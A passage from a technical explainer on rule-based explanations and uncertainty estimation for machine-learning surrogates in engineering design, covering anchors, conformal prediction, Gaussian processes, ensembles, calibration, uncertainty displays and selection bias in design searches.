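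Amoukou and Brunel estimate probabilities from the original data rather than from altered cases. On three datasets, their rules were right for 95% to 97% of the new cases they covered, compared with 92% to 96% for Anchors, and covered slightly more cases. The improvement is modest, and the method needs data from designs like the one in question.

Better sampling doesn't solve every problem with Anchors. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) reports tests of Anchors on decision trees, which show directly which features determine each output. Anchors failed to give rules that were both short and precise, whether the altered cases followed the distribution of the data or a uniform one. Its rules often included features that the tree had not used for that case.

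### High precision, low coverage

A rule that lists the exact values of all 37 features of a frame has a precision of 1, because only one frame meets it. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early account of anchors, notes that longer and more specific rules have lower coverage. *XAudit* (2022) analyses how much an auditor can learn from anchors and gives an extreme case, using some simple models whose output never changes when every input is multiplied by the same positive number. A vendor of such a model could truthfully give the auditor a rule that covers only scaled copies of one design, which would reveal almost nothing else about the model.

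Low coverage also makes a rule hard to test. If only 5 of 4,500 known frames meet the conditions and all five reach 1.5 in simulation, the true share of such frames that reach 1.5 could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Vendors should therefore report coverage alongside precision, and preferably the number of known designs behind each figure.

A rule with wide coverage can also mislead, because its precision is an average over all the cases it covers. Suppose that 15 of the 200 sampled frames have down tubes between 2.2 and 2.3 mm, and that all ten failures are among them. The rule "at least 2.2 mm" still has a precision of 0.95, but it holds for only a third of the frames closest to its limit. Amoukou and Brunel require a rule to reach the target probability at every combination of values it allows. In this example, this would raise the limit to about 2.3 mm. Even then, the rule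 can hide a group of exceptions that depend on features it does not mention.

### Sharp thresholds and long rules

With the one-input toy surrogate, s = 0.4 + 0.8t, the rule "if the down tube is at least 1.375 mm, the predicted safety factor is at least 1.5" has no exceptions. The 1.375 mm threshold comes from the builder's choice of 1.5, and the prediction rises steadily through it, from 1.48 at 1.35 mm to 1.52 at 1.40 mm. A reader who sees only the rule might wrongly conclude that something happens to the frame at 1.375 mm.

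Other thresholds do have a physical cause. For example, a tube can crumple suddenly under load if its wall is too thin. The builder can run the surrogate at several thicknesses around the limit to see whether its output changes gradually or jumps. A jump would need a further check by simulation, because a surrogate made of decision trees changes its output in steps even where the physics is smooth.

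A rule can also predict a number instead of a pass or a fail. One of Amoukou and Brunel's rules, from hourly records of bicycle hire in Washington, predicts a demand of 20 on working days when the hour is between 5.5 and 6.5. The limits have no meaning of their own, since 6 is the only whole hour between them. The mean error for the records that meet the rule is 12, so the prediction is rough. A rule for frames could similarly give a typical predicted safety factor and how much it varies.

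Long rules are also hard to use because someone who remembers only part of a rule is using a different rule with lower precision. In the imaginary rule search for the steel frame, leaving out "steel" reduced the precision from 0.95 to 0.80. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* aims for seven features, give or take two, a limit taken from 1956 psychological research, not from tests on engineers. Most anchors are well below this limit. In Amoukou and Brunel's results on health survey data, 704 of 991 anchors had a single condition, and only 17 had ten or more. But anchors tend to be longest when a prediction is close to the threshold, which is when the builder most needs to read every condition.

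### Learned rules and design codes

A design code is a published set of requirements that a structure or product must meet to count as safe, such as a minimum wall thickness for steel tubes. The learned rule "if the frame is steel and the down-tube wall is at least 2.2 mm, the predicted safety factor is at least 1.5" looks similar, but thinner tubes may also pass and a few thicker ones may fail. A committee writing a code can review test results and failures in service, and add a margin for poor material or workmanship. The 2.2 mm limit comes from the surrogate's predictions and the edge of a bin, and includes no such margin.

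An engineering firm can compare the learned rules with its established ones. Bobek and Mozolewski did this for a coal-cutting machine called a shearer, using a model that identifies the machine's operating state from sensor readings. Experts had already written rules for these states. The researchers kept the experts' rules fixed, so only the learned rule could change when the two conflicted. The contradiction score fell by 69%, far more than on the benchmark datasets, and the F1 score rose by 15%. Identifying a machine's operating state is a different task from judging whether a new part is strong enough.

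This kind of repair can also hide a fault in the model. Suppose a code requires a tube wall of at least 1.5 mm, but the surrogate predicts that 1.2 mm is enough. Restricting the learned rule to walls of at least 1.5 mm removes the conflict from the explanation, but the surrogate still accepts a 1.2 mm wall. The surrogate's developer may have left out a load that the code allows for. The builder should see the original conflict as well as the repaired rule.

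### What a logical guarantee covers

Ordinary anchors often have exceptions, unlike rules with a logical guarantee. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* used a solver to look for exceptions to anchors on five datasets. It found at least one for 80.5% to 99.7% of the anchors on four datasets, and for 3.0% on the fifth. In *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022) found exceptions to about 87.0% of anchors on income data, and to 97.4% of the rules from another method, which had checked them only against records in the database.

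These figures make anchors look worse than they are, since a precision target of 0.95 allows exceptions and some of the exceptions could never occur. Other exceptions are real. One anchor for a pit viper classified any animal without hair, milk, teeth or fins as a reptile. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The guaranteed rule for the viper needed six conditions, not four. On a German credit dataset with 21 features, guaranteed rules averaged 9.0 conditions, compared with 2.2 for anchors.

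Some of the extra conditions only rule out impossible designs. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring relations between features can also greatly increase the number of redundant explanations. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, learn such relations from the training data and make the solver skip any combination that breaks them. For neural networks on the income data, this cut the average length of the shortest explanations from 7.5 features to 3.0.

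The guarantee then holds only where the learned relations hold. These relations had no exceptions in the training data but were about 99% accurate on new data, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* calls finding the right constraints a major difficulty. A search tool makes this worse because it is built to propose unusual designs. Suppose that, in every known frame, a down tube of at least 1.2 mm comes with chain stays of at least 0.8 mm. If the solver assumes this always holds, it can prove that the two-input toy surrogate predicts at least 1.56 for any down tube of at least 1.2 mm. But if a weight-saving tool then proposes a 1.2 mm down tube with 0.4 mm chain stays, the surrogate predicts only 1.36. Yu and colleagues can list the relations each explanation relies on, so a builder could spot one that only reflects past builders' habits.

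Even when every assumption is correct, the proof covers only the surrogate, whose prediction was 0.55 too high in the first example of an error. To guarantee the frame's actual safety factor, the builder also needs a limit on the prediction error. If the surrogate never overestimates by more than 0.55 for frames that meet the rule, then a rule that guarantees a prediction of at least 2.05 also guarantees an actual safety factor of at least 1.5. An engineer has to estimate this limit from simulations and physical tests, because the solver analyses only the surrogate.

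## How is a prediction's uncertainty estimated and shown?

Rules and counterfactuals describe only the surrogate, so an engineer also needs an estimate of how far a prediction may be from the true value. The remedy depends on the source of the uncertainty. More simulations help if the surrogate was trained on too few similar designs, and physical tests help if the simulation is inaccurate. If the parts vary, the design needs a larger margin or tighter manufacturing tolerances.

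### Scatter, missing data and the limits of simulation

Ten frames welded from the same drawing will not all bear the same load, because tube walls, steel and welds vary. This variation causes aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not remove. Testing another hundred frames would measure the variation more precisely but would not reduce it.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge or data, and more data could reduce it. If the training data contain few frames with a 3.38 mm down-tube wall, the surrogate's prediction for such a frame is partly a guess. Simulating more thick-walled frames and retraining would improve the prediction. *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates* (2025) combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty for a loaded bracket that fails if its free end bends too far. The aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the metal's stiffness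 and the force on the bracket, and the epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the surrogate that replaces the slow simulation.

The gap between simulation and reality is also missing knowledge, but more simulations cannot reduce it. A thousand more simulated bicycle frames would still lack the rounded fillets of real ones, for example. Only physical measurements can reveal the gap. A standard approach, named after the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan, writes

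measured value = simulated value + discrepancy + measurement error

and estimates the discrepancy from a small number of tests. Suppose a builder loads three frames until they fail and finds safety factors 0.35, 0.25 and 0.30 below the simulated ones. The builder could then subtract about 0.3 from the predictions for similar frames, though three tests reveal little about different ones.

Davis and Renganathan (2026) apply this approach to aerodynamics in *A Bayesian latent Gaussian process framework for aerodynamic uncertainty quantification*. They train a surrogate on plentiful, easily obtained data and correct it with sparse measurements, allowing for errors in both the test settings and the readings. Between 94.2% and 95.8% of the corrected surrogate's samples fell inside the published 95% intervals for the true values. *A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model*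 (2026) similarly uses wind-tunnel pressures to correct errors in simulated flow, such as slightly wrong suction peaks.

An engineer can easily mistake a surrogate's leftover errors for aleatoric uncertainty. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained one surrogate to estimate the typical size of its own errors. They used simulations that give the same result every time for the same design and settings, so the estimate measured detail that the surrogate had failed to learn, and a better surrogate could reduce it. With physical measurements, part of the estimate would reflect real scatter.

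### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts a new design's performance, such as its safety factor, from its similarity to designs that the engineer has already simulated. Before any simulations, every design's safety factor is equally uncertain, with a standard deviation σ₀. A formula called the kernel uses the distance between two designs to set how strongly their safety factors should be correlated. Each simulation reduces the uncertainty for the simulated design and those near it.

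With one common kernel and a single simulated frame, the standard deviation for a frame at distance d is

σ(d) = σ₀ √(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

The length ℓ sets how quickly the safety factor can change with the dimensions. In this example, σ₀ = 0.4, ℓ = 0.5 mm, and the frames differ only in the wall thickness of the down tube. The predicted safety factor has a standard deviation of 0.08 for a frame 0.1 mm from the simulated one. The standard deviation rises to 0.32 at 0.5 mm and 0.40 at 1.5 mm, the same as without the simulation.

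The uncertainty in this formula depends on the kernel and on which designs the engineer has simulated, but not directly on the simulated safety factors. If a tube suddenly buckles at some thickness between two simulated designs, the Gaussian process may still give a narrow range there, because a smooth kernel rules out sudden changes. According to *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026), the uncertainty is coherent only if the kernel, the starting assumptions and the assumed noise are right, and some error in these is nearly certain in practical chemistry models.

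For large problems, engineers can attach a Gaussian process to a neural network. Tangsali and colleagues tested a version in which the network turns each point on a car's surface into a list of learned features, and the Gaussian process measures distances between those lists. This assumes that the network gives unfamiliar cars different features from familiar ones. If the features are nearly the same, the distance is small and the estimated uncertainty stays low.

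### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of surrogates trained separately on the same data. Neural networks start from random values and process the data in random order, so each one turns out slightly different. The average of their predictions is the ensemble's prediction, and the spread is an estimate of the epistemic uncertainty. For example, if five surrogates predict safety factors of 1.49, 1.55, 1.58, 1.60 and 1.68 for a frame, the ensemble's prediction is 1.58 and the standard deviation is 0.07.

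The method assumes that the surrogates' predictions differ where they are wrong. If thick down tubes always came with thick chain stays in the training data, all five surrogates could give similar predictions for a frame with thin stays and still be wrong. The spread also does not include error in the simulations that produced the training data.

A small ensemble gives only a rough estimate of its own spread. Under ideal conditions, the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from S surrogates is about 1/√(2(S − 1)), which is 35% for five surrogates and 21% for twelve. *Uncertainty-guided active learning for surrogate prediction of stream-finishing wear fields* (2026), which studies how a flow of abrasive grains wears a part's surface, uses twelve because a larger ensemble brought no further improvement. The researchers use the spread to decide which cases to simulate next.

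Training many large networks takes a lot of computation. Monte Carlo dropout is an alternative that takes less because it needs only one network. Each time it makes a prediction, the program randomly switches off some of the network's internal units. Twenty runs on the same input give twenty slightly different predictions, and their spread is used to estimate the uncertainty.

### Calibration and coverage

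An engineer can test the calibration of any of these estimates on designs with known results. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For intervals, it is usually measured by interval coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the intervals. About 95% of a tool's 95% intervals should contain the true value. If the test designs have only simulated results, the engineer uses those as the true values.

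Tangsali and colleagues trained surrogates on 3,252 simulated cars with a sloping "fastback" rear. The surrogates then predicted the air's pressure and friction at every point on the surface of 100 other fastbacks. The raw 95% intervals were too narrow for all three methods. The researchers used a separate 100 cars to calculate a correction factor,

s = √(average of (error ÷ stated standard deviation)²)

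and multiplied the stated standard deviations by it. They calculated one factor for pressure and one for each of the three components of friction.

| Method | Coverage before correction | Correction factors | Coverage after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 90.0% | 1.19 to 1.40 | 94.9% |
| Ensemble of five | 68.1% | 2.61 to 3.44 | 95.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 51.1% | 3.62 to 5.01 | 94.8% |

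The Gaussian process came closest before correction mainly because it included the estimate of leftover error, which the other two methods lacked. Its distance-based part was only about a tenth the size of its total standard deviation. For the five bicycle surrogates, a correction factor of 3 would raise the standard deviation from 0.07 to 0.21 and widen the 95% interval from 1.44–1.72 to 1.17–1.99.

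A useful interval has good coverage and is also reasonably narrow. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prediction of 0.7 ± 100, which is useless however reliably the interval contains the true value. Among methods with similar coverage, the one with the narrowest intervals is the most informative.

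An engineer who wants to find the worst predictions also needs the uncertainty to be largest where the errors are largest. In the test on fastbacks, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.73 for the Gaussian process, 0.56 for dropout and 0.55 for the ensemble, where 1 is a perfect match. The correction fixed the coverage but did not improve the ranking, because it multiplied every standard deviation by the same factor.

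### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds intervals directly from the surrogate's past errors. In the split version, the engineer sets aside some simulated designs and does not train the surrogate on them. With n of these calibration designs and a target coverage of 1 − α, the procedure is:

1. Run the surrogate on each calibration design and record the absolute error, which is the size of the difference between the prediction and the simulated result.
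2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the error in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it q.
4. Give each new design an interval from its prediction minus q to its prediction plus q.

In an invented example, the builder has 99 calibration frames and wants 90% coverage. The position is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, and the 90th smallest error is 0.35. The builder is considering two of the steel frames that MCD recommended, with predicted safety factors of 1.58 and 2.06.

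| Predicted safety factor | 90% interval | Position relative to the required 1.5 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 1.23 to 1.93 | On both sides | Simulate the frame, or choose a stronger one |
| 2.06 | 1.71 to 2.41 | Entirely above | Go on to a physical prototype |

Judged by the predictions alone, both frames meet the requirement, and the builder might choose between them by cost or looks. Once the intervals are included, the builder can't tell from the surrogate whether the 1.58 frame passes. The interval is equally wide for every frame, so the builder could get the same result by raising the pass mark for predictions from 1.5 to 1.85.

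The intervals don't include the simulation's error. If the simulation also overestimates strength by 0.35, the lower limit for the frame predicted at 2.06 falls from 1.71 to 1.36, so the next step for that frame is a prototype rather than a production run.

The procedure works because, if the new frame comes from the same source as the 99 calibration frames, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted. The chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error is therefore 90 in 100. The required condition, called exchangeability, can fail when a search selects frames because their predictions are high.

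Conformal prediction does not assume a particular shape for the errors or a particular kind of surrogate. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) does list one condition on training, which is that the order of the data must not affect the resulting surrogate. This condition matters for versions that use the same designs for training and calibration.

The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 calibration frames that the builder might have drawn. If the errors in the set drawn are unusually small, the intervals may be too narrow. The formula that Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues give for this variation puts the chance that the builder's intervals cover less than 85% of new frames at about 6%. With 19 calibration frames, the chance is about 20%.

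Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues therefore propose a guarantee about the one set of intervals the engineer has. By the same formula, a builder who takes the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th has about a 97% chance of covering at least 90% of new frames, but the intervals are wider.

A builder who worries only about overestimated strength can subtract each simulated result from its prediction and sort the signed errors. If the 90th smallest is 0.27, the simulated value should be at least the prediction minus 0.27 for 90% of new frames. The lower limit for the frame predicted at 1.58 is then 1.31, which is still too low.

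### Average coverage and intervals that vary in width

Intervals with the right overall coverage can still have the wrong coverage for the designs that matter most. Suppose 76 of 80 ordinary frames fall inside their intervals, but only 14 of 20 very light ones do. Overall coverage is 90%, but it is 95% for the ordinary frames and 70% for the light ones. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* confirms that conformal methods cannot guarantee coverage for each individual input without further assumptions.

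One remedy is to calibrate each group of designs separately, which requires enough calibration designs in every group. Another is to vary the interval's width from design to design. The engineer estimates a typical error σ for each design, for instance from an ensemble, and divides each calibration error by that design's σ before sorting. The interval for a new design is its prediction ± qσ.

This can reverse the builder's decision. Suppose q is now 1.8, and σ is 0.15 for the 1.58 frame but 0.35 for the 2.06 frame, whose 3.38 mm down tube has few neighbours in the data. The intervals become 1.31 to 1.85 and 1.43 to 2.69. Both now include 1.5, so the 2.06 frame, which looked safe, also needs a simulation.

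*Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) tested both remedies on steel's resistance to repeated loading, a property that matters for most load-bearing parts. It compared seven ways of building intervals over 50 random splits of the data. Scaling the errors gave nearly even coverage across low, medium and high strengths and barely widened the intervals. Calibrating each group separately gave the most even coverage, but the intervals were somewhat wider.

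Jia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates*, trained a surrogate on 400 simulated cars to predict a lower and an upper limit for each car's drag coefficient. The raw 90% intervals contained the simulated value for 42 of 50 test cars. Conformal calibration extended each end of the intervals by an amount based on past misses, which raised the count to 47. Fifty cars are too few to measure coverage precisely, but coverage averaged just under 90% over 500 random divisions of the 400 training cars.

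The same researchers predicted the pressure at each point on the cars' surfaces. The intervals, whose widths varied from point to point, contained the pressure at 90.3% of the points across all 50 test cars, but at less than 90% of the points on 15 of the cars. A more cautious calibration, which treats each car as one case, reduced the number of cars below 90% to six and made the intervals 13% wider on average. An engineer who approves one car at a time would probably prefer the wider intervals.

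### Displays for a single prediction

The possible displays depend on the method's output. A conformal interval gives only two endpoints, an ensemble gives a few separate predictions, and a Gaussian process gives a full probability distribution. To compare displays for the two frames, we assume the simulated value is normally distributed around the prediction, with a 90% probability of falling inside the first pair of intervals. The standard deviation is then 0.35/1.645, or about 0.21.

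| Display | Frame predicted at 1.58 | Frame predicted at 2.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% error bar | 1.23 to 1.93 | 1.71 to 2.41 |
| Dotplot with 20 dots | 7 dots below 1.5 | No dots below 1.5 |
| Probability of missing 1.5 | 35% | 0.4% |

An error bar is a line spanning an interval, usually with a mark at the prediction. It suits quick screening, because an engineer can line up dozens of candidates against a required value and pick out the bars that cross it. *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026) uses 95% conformal intervals this way, to help designers identify car designs whose predicted injury scores are close to a safety threshold and send them for full simulation. Each bar needs a label for the interval it shows, since the bar for the frame with a predicted value of 1.58 could run from 1.37 to 1.79 for one standard deviation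 or from 1.16 to 2.00 for 95%.

A density plot draws the whole distribution as a curve that is highest over the most probable values. It is most useful when the distribution has an unusual shape. For example, three surrogates in an ensemble might predict a safety factor of 2.0 for a frame made of thin-walled tubes, and two might predict 1.0 because they have learned that such tubes buckle. The average is 1.6, which is far from all five predictions. An error bar centred on 1.6 would hide the disagreement, while a density plot would show two peaks, and the builder would know to check for buckling.

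A quantile dotplot replaces the curve with a fixed number of dots, each representing an equal share of the probability. With 20 dots, each stands for 5%, and the builder can count seven below 1.5 for the 1.58 frame. This suits a decision that depends on a moderate chance of falling short, because the reader can count the dots below any threshold, including one the display's designer did not foresee. Dotplots are too coarse to show rare failures. Even with 100 dots, none would fall below 1.5 for the 2.06 frame, although it could still miss the requirement.

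The display can also give the probability of missing the requirement as a number. This suits a final decision to accept or reject a frame, because the engineer can weigh the probability against the costs. If building a weak frame costs 20 times as much as rejecting a sound one, accepting has the lower expected cost when the probability is below 1/21, or about 5%. The 2.06 frame, at 0.4%, is well below this limit, and the 1.58 frame is far above it. The 0.4% figure depends heavily on the assumed normal distribution, because 99 calibration errors are too few to confirm a rate of 1 in 250.

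The probability should also include the scatter between parts, such as variation in tubes and welds. If this scatter has a standard deviation of 0.10 and is independent of the surrogate's error, the total standard deviation is √(0.21² + 0.10²), or about 0.235. Leaving out a source of uncertainty may matter most for the designs that look safest. Including the scatter raises the probability of missing 1.5 only from 35% to 37% for the 1.58 frame, but roughly doubles it for the 2.06 frame, from 0.4% to 0.9%.

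Animated draws show one possible outcome after another, each for a fraction of a second. Each prediction from an ensemble can serve as one draw. Animation suits comparisons between designs whose errors are correlated. Suppose five surrogates predict 1.49, 1.55, 1.58, 1.60 and 1.68 for frame A, and each predicts exactly 0.05 less for frame B. The two error bars mostly overlap, so a builder might conclude that the predictions can't show which frame is stronger. In the animation, A is stronger in every draw. An ensemble of five provides only five draws, so a smooth animation needs more surrogates or a method such as dropout, which can produce as many draws as the engineer wants.

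### Displays for curves, surfaces and trade-offs

A fan chart shows how a prediction's uncertainty varies with a quantity such as time, load or wall thickness. It has a line for the prediction and several shaded bands around it, such as 50%, 80% and 95%, with the narrowest band darkest. Tangsali and colleagues use a single 95% band around the predicted movement of part of a car's footwell during the 125 milliseconds of a simulated crash.

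These charts are useful for choosing a value along the range. In the one-input toy surrogate, s = 0.4 + 0.8t, the prediction reaches 1.5 at a wall thickness of 1.375 mm. With a 90% band of ± 0.35, the lower edge of the band reaches 1.5 only at about 1.81 mm. The builder can read both thicknesses from the chart and decide how much extra steel to use for the added assurance.

An uncertainty map colours the surface of a part by the standard deviation or interval width at each point. It is useful for deciding where to look more closely, for example where to attach a strain gauge to a prototype. In Jia and colleagues' study of cars, the intervals tended to be wider around complicated shapes. The first maps also had isolated streaks near the windscreen, mirrors and wheels, which made them hard to interpret. Penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring points during training reduced the local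 variation by 74% and narrowed the intervals by 6% to 8%, with almost no change in coverage.

Tangsali and colleagues mapped the uncertainty on estate cars for a surrogate trained only on fastbacks. The uncertainty was highest around the rear, where the two shapes differ. With dropout, part of the pattern in a map is noise from the random runs. For the air flow around a wing section, the ranking of points by uncertainty from five runs had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from 40 runs. With 20 runs, the correlation rose to 0.98.

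An engineer cannot find the uncertainty of the whole part by adding up the values in an uncertainty map, because errors at neighbouring points often go in the same direction and so do not cancel out. For the ensemble, Tangsali and colleagues calculated each car's drag from each surrogate's complete prediction. The standard deviation of a car's drag values was 15 to 22 times as large as when they treated the errors at different points as independent. For a frame, the equivalent method is to find the highest stress in each surrogate's stress field, convert it to a safety factor, and show the spread of the safety factors.

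The last display, a Pareto front with an uncertainty band, is for conflicting goals. The front consists of the designs that no other design dominates, which are the kind MCD's search favours. When the builder left the material open, MCD returned three frames that form a small front: 1.75 kg with a predicted safety factor of 1.58, 2.21 kg with 1.82, and 2.81 kg with 1.91. Shading ± 0.35 around the predicted safety factors turns the line through the three designs into a band.

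The builder can use the band to choose a compromise. Its lower edge is at 1.23, 1.47 and 1.56 for the three frames, from lightest to heaviest, so only the 2.81 kg frame is clearly above 1.5. That frame looks like a poor choice on the predictions alone, because 0.60 kg of extra metal adds only 0.09 to the safety factor. The lower edge for the 2.21 kg frame is just 0.03 below 1.5, so simulating that frame is the obvious next step. A good result would let the builder save 0.60 kg.

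### In what sense an uncertainty display is an explanation

An uncertainty display shows how far to trust an output, but not why the model gave it. The builder cannot tell from "1.23 to 1.93" whether the surrogate relied on the down tube, the chain stays or the material. In the first conformal example, every frame gets the same ± 0.35. A surrogate that worked differently but made the same predictions and errors would produce an identical display.

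Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* that uncertainty can still serve as an explanation in itself. High epistemic uncertainty is a sign that the model had too little training data near the case. This gives the builder a reason to doubt a prediction of 1.58, but it does not explain why the surrogate predicted 1.58 rather than 1.3.

Zhu and colleagues also use a classification model's uncertainty to decide which other explanation to give, if any. When epistemic uncertainty is high, they withhold the explanation, because it would describe a model that has learned little about such cases. When only aleatoric uncertainty is high, the case is probably close to a boundary between classes, so they give a counterfactual. When both are low, they give feature scores. In their experiments, counterfactuals tended to be closer to the original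 case when aleatoric uncertainty was higher, which supports giving counterfactuals in such cases.

A surrogate trained on repeatable simulations has little aleatoric uncertainty, so the rule about withholding explanations is the main one that would apply to the bicycle frame. If the ensemble's predictions for the 3.38 mm down tube vary widely, the builder should simulate similar frames and retrain the surrogate before studying its rules or counterfactuals. Son and colleagues propose a similar combination for cars, in which engineers use both the regions that drive a prediction and those where it is uncertain to choose the next simulations. They present this as a concept and have not yet tested whether it helps engineers choose better simulations.

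## When do uncertainty displays mislead?

A 90% interval around a frame's predicted safety factor can mislead a builder even when the method that produced it works as designed. For the frame that a tool recommends, the chance that the interval contains the simulated value may be far below 90%, or the builder may misread a correct interval.

### Coverage on average and for one design

Because conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average, its intervals can miss the true value for every design of a rare kind. Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 has an unusual joint, and the surrogate badly overestimates every such frame. A set of 99 calibration frames has about a 91% chance of containing none of them, so the calibration errors usually don't reflect the problem. The intervals can miss the true value for all of these frames and still cover it for 90% of frames overall.

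Average coverage is least useful to someone who looks only at the most promising cases, where coverage may be far below the stated rate (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an example from drug discovery in which conformal prediction listed the outcomes it could not rule out for each compound. The stated error rate was 1%, but more than 30% of the compounds listed only as "active" were inactive.

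Selection can also make prediction sets too cautious. Jin and Ren tested standard conformal prediction on about 41,000 compounds screened against HIV. The prediction sets left out the true result too often for the compounds with the lowest predicted activity and too rarely for those with the highest. The pattern reversed when they scored the errors differently.

Intervals calibrated separately for each output can also mislead an engineer who needs several predictions to be right at once. In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025) trained a surrogate on simulated glider wings and calculated intervals for 14 of its outputs, such as lift and drag. When they calibrated each output separately at 95%, all 14 intervals contained the simulated values for only 58% of ordinary test wings. Calibrating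 instead on the largest of the 14 scaled errors for each wing raised this joint coverage to 94.7%, but made the intervals about twice as wide.

### The design that a search picks

A search that ranks designs by a surrogate's predictions tends to pick designs that the surrogate overestimates, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *WingBench* that the average overestimate grows with the number of candidates and the size of its errors.

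Suppose the builder's intervals are the prediction ± 0.35 and contain the simulated safety factor for 90% of frames. The errors are normally distributed, so the surrogate overestimates 5% of frames by more than 0.35. If the builder compares 20 frames that would all have the same safety factor in simulation, the frame with the highest prediction is the one with the largest positive error. Its interval contains the simulated value only if the surrogate overestimates none of the 20 by more than 0.35, which has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The expected coverage over all 20 frames is still 90%.

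The effect is smaller when the frames differ in strength, because a high prediction is then partly due to real strength. The last column of the table assumes that the simulated safety factors vary as much as the errors do.

| Frames compared | Coverage for the top frame, all equally strong | Coverage for the top frame, strengths vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | about 66% |
| 100 | 0.6% | about 44% |
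| 1,000 | almost 0 | about 19% |

Design tools often compare more than 1,000 candidates. The car-design tool in *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* assesses thousands of candidates in each run before any full simulation.

Experiments confirm that coverage on random designs is a poor guide to coverage on selected ones. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) studies searches that use a surrogate's uncertainty to decide what to test next. With standard methods, coverage looked reasonable on randomly held-out points but varied wildly at the points the search chose. When the search used conformal prediction, coverage stayed close to the target on both sets of points.

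A search may also favour designs that engineers cannot check by simulation. In WingBench, a surrogate scores an aircraft wing in about a second, while simulating the air flow takes about 30 core hours. One search method made 4,096 surrogate evaluations and then simulated the 32 wings with the highest predictions. None of these simulations gave a usable score at low load, while 26% did at medium load and 37% at high load. The surrogate had learned only from successful simulations, so it often predicted high scores for the kinds of wing whose simulations tend to fail. A failed simulation does not prove that a wing is bad, but it leaves the engineer unable to confirm the surrogate's confident prediction.

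### Simulating the chosen design, or correcting its interval

The most direct remedy is to run a new simulation of the chosen design. Fath Lipaei and colleagues did this for 20 wings selected from 16,384 candidates. They had accepted a wing only if its intervals met the requirements for lift, stability and loads, and it was close enough to the training data. They simulated each wing at three speeds. All 20 wings met the requirements, and in 58 of the 60 simulations, all 14 values fell inside their 95% intervals.

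Selection evidently did little harm here. The surrogate was very accurate, and the joint intervals were generous, containing 99.8% of the individual values. In both misses, the surrogate had underestimated drag, which the search was meant to reduce. Fath Lipaei and colleagues present the result only as a check on these wings.

Simulating only the final few designs may come too late if the search has already concentrated where the surrogate is wrong. Yang and colleagues compared the method that simulated a fixed list of designs with one that used each simulation result to correct its later proposals. At medium load, the fixed list produced a valid wing in four of ten searches, and the feedback method in all ten. The valid wings were almost equally good, with average lift-to-drag ratios of about 33.2 for the fixed list and 33.0 with feedback. At low load, even the feedback method produced a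 valid wing in only six of ten searches.

When simulation takes too much computation, the engineer can correct the interval instead. Jin and Ren recalculate it using only the calibration cases that the same selection rule would have picked in place of the new case. If the builder shortlists the top tenth of 1,000 frames, about 10 of the 99 calibration frames would qualify, and the 90% interval would extend as far as the largest of their errors. If the builder keeps only the top frame, usually no calibration frame qualifies, and the interval is infinitely wide. The guarantee also requires the candidates to come from the same source as the calibration frames, and frames generated by a search do not.

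Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, deal with generated designs by giving each calibration error a weight:

probability that the search proposes such a design ÷ probability of such a design in the training data

Suppose very light frames make up 10 of 100 calibration frames but 60% of the search's proposals. Each light frame has a weight of 6 and each of the others about 0.44, so the interval depends mostly on the errors for light frames. The method also gives the new frame a weight and treats its unknown error as infinite. If the new frame is light, it has 6 of the total weight of 106, or about 6%, and a 90% interval is still finite. If only 5 of the 100 calibration frames were light, each would have a weight of 12. A new light frame would then have 12 of 112, or about 11%, and the 90% interval would be infinitely wide.

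Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on protein design, aiming for a brighter glow or a better virus shell for gene therapy. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target. But when there were few training examples and the search strongly favoured high predictions, many intervals spanned the whole range of measured brightness. For the virus shells, more than 17% of the designs from the most aggressive search had infinitely wide intervals. An engineer can learn little from such an interval except that the search has moved too far from the data.

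The interval widths can still help an engineer decide how far to push a search. For proteins designed to glow red, the predicted brightness kept rising as the search became more aggressive, so the predictions alone would have given no reason to stop. But beyond a certain setting, fewer of the proteins had an interval entirely above the brightness of an existing protein.

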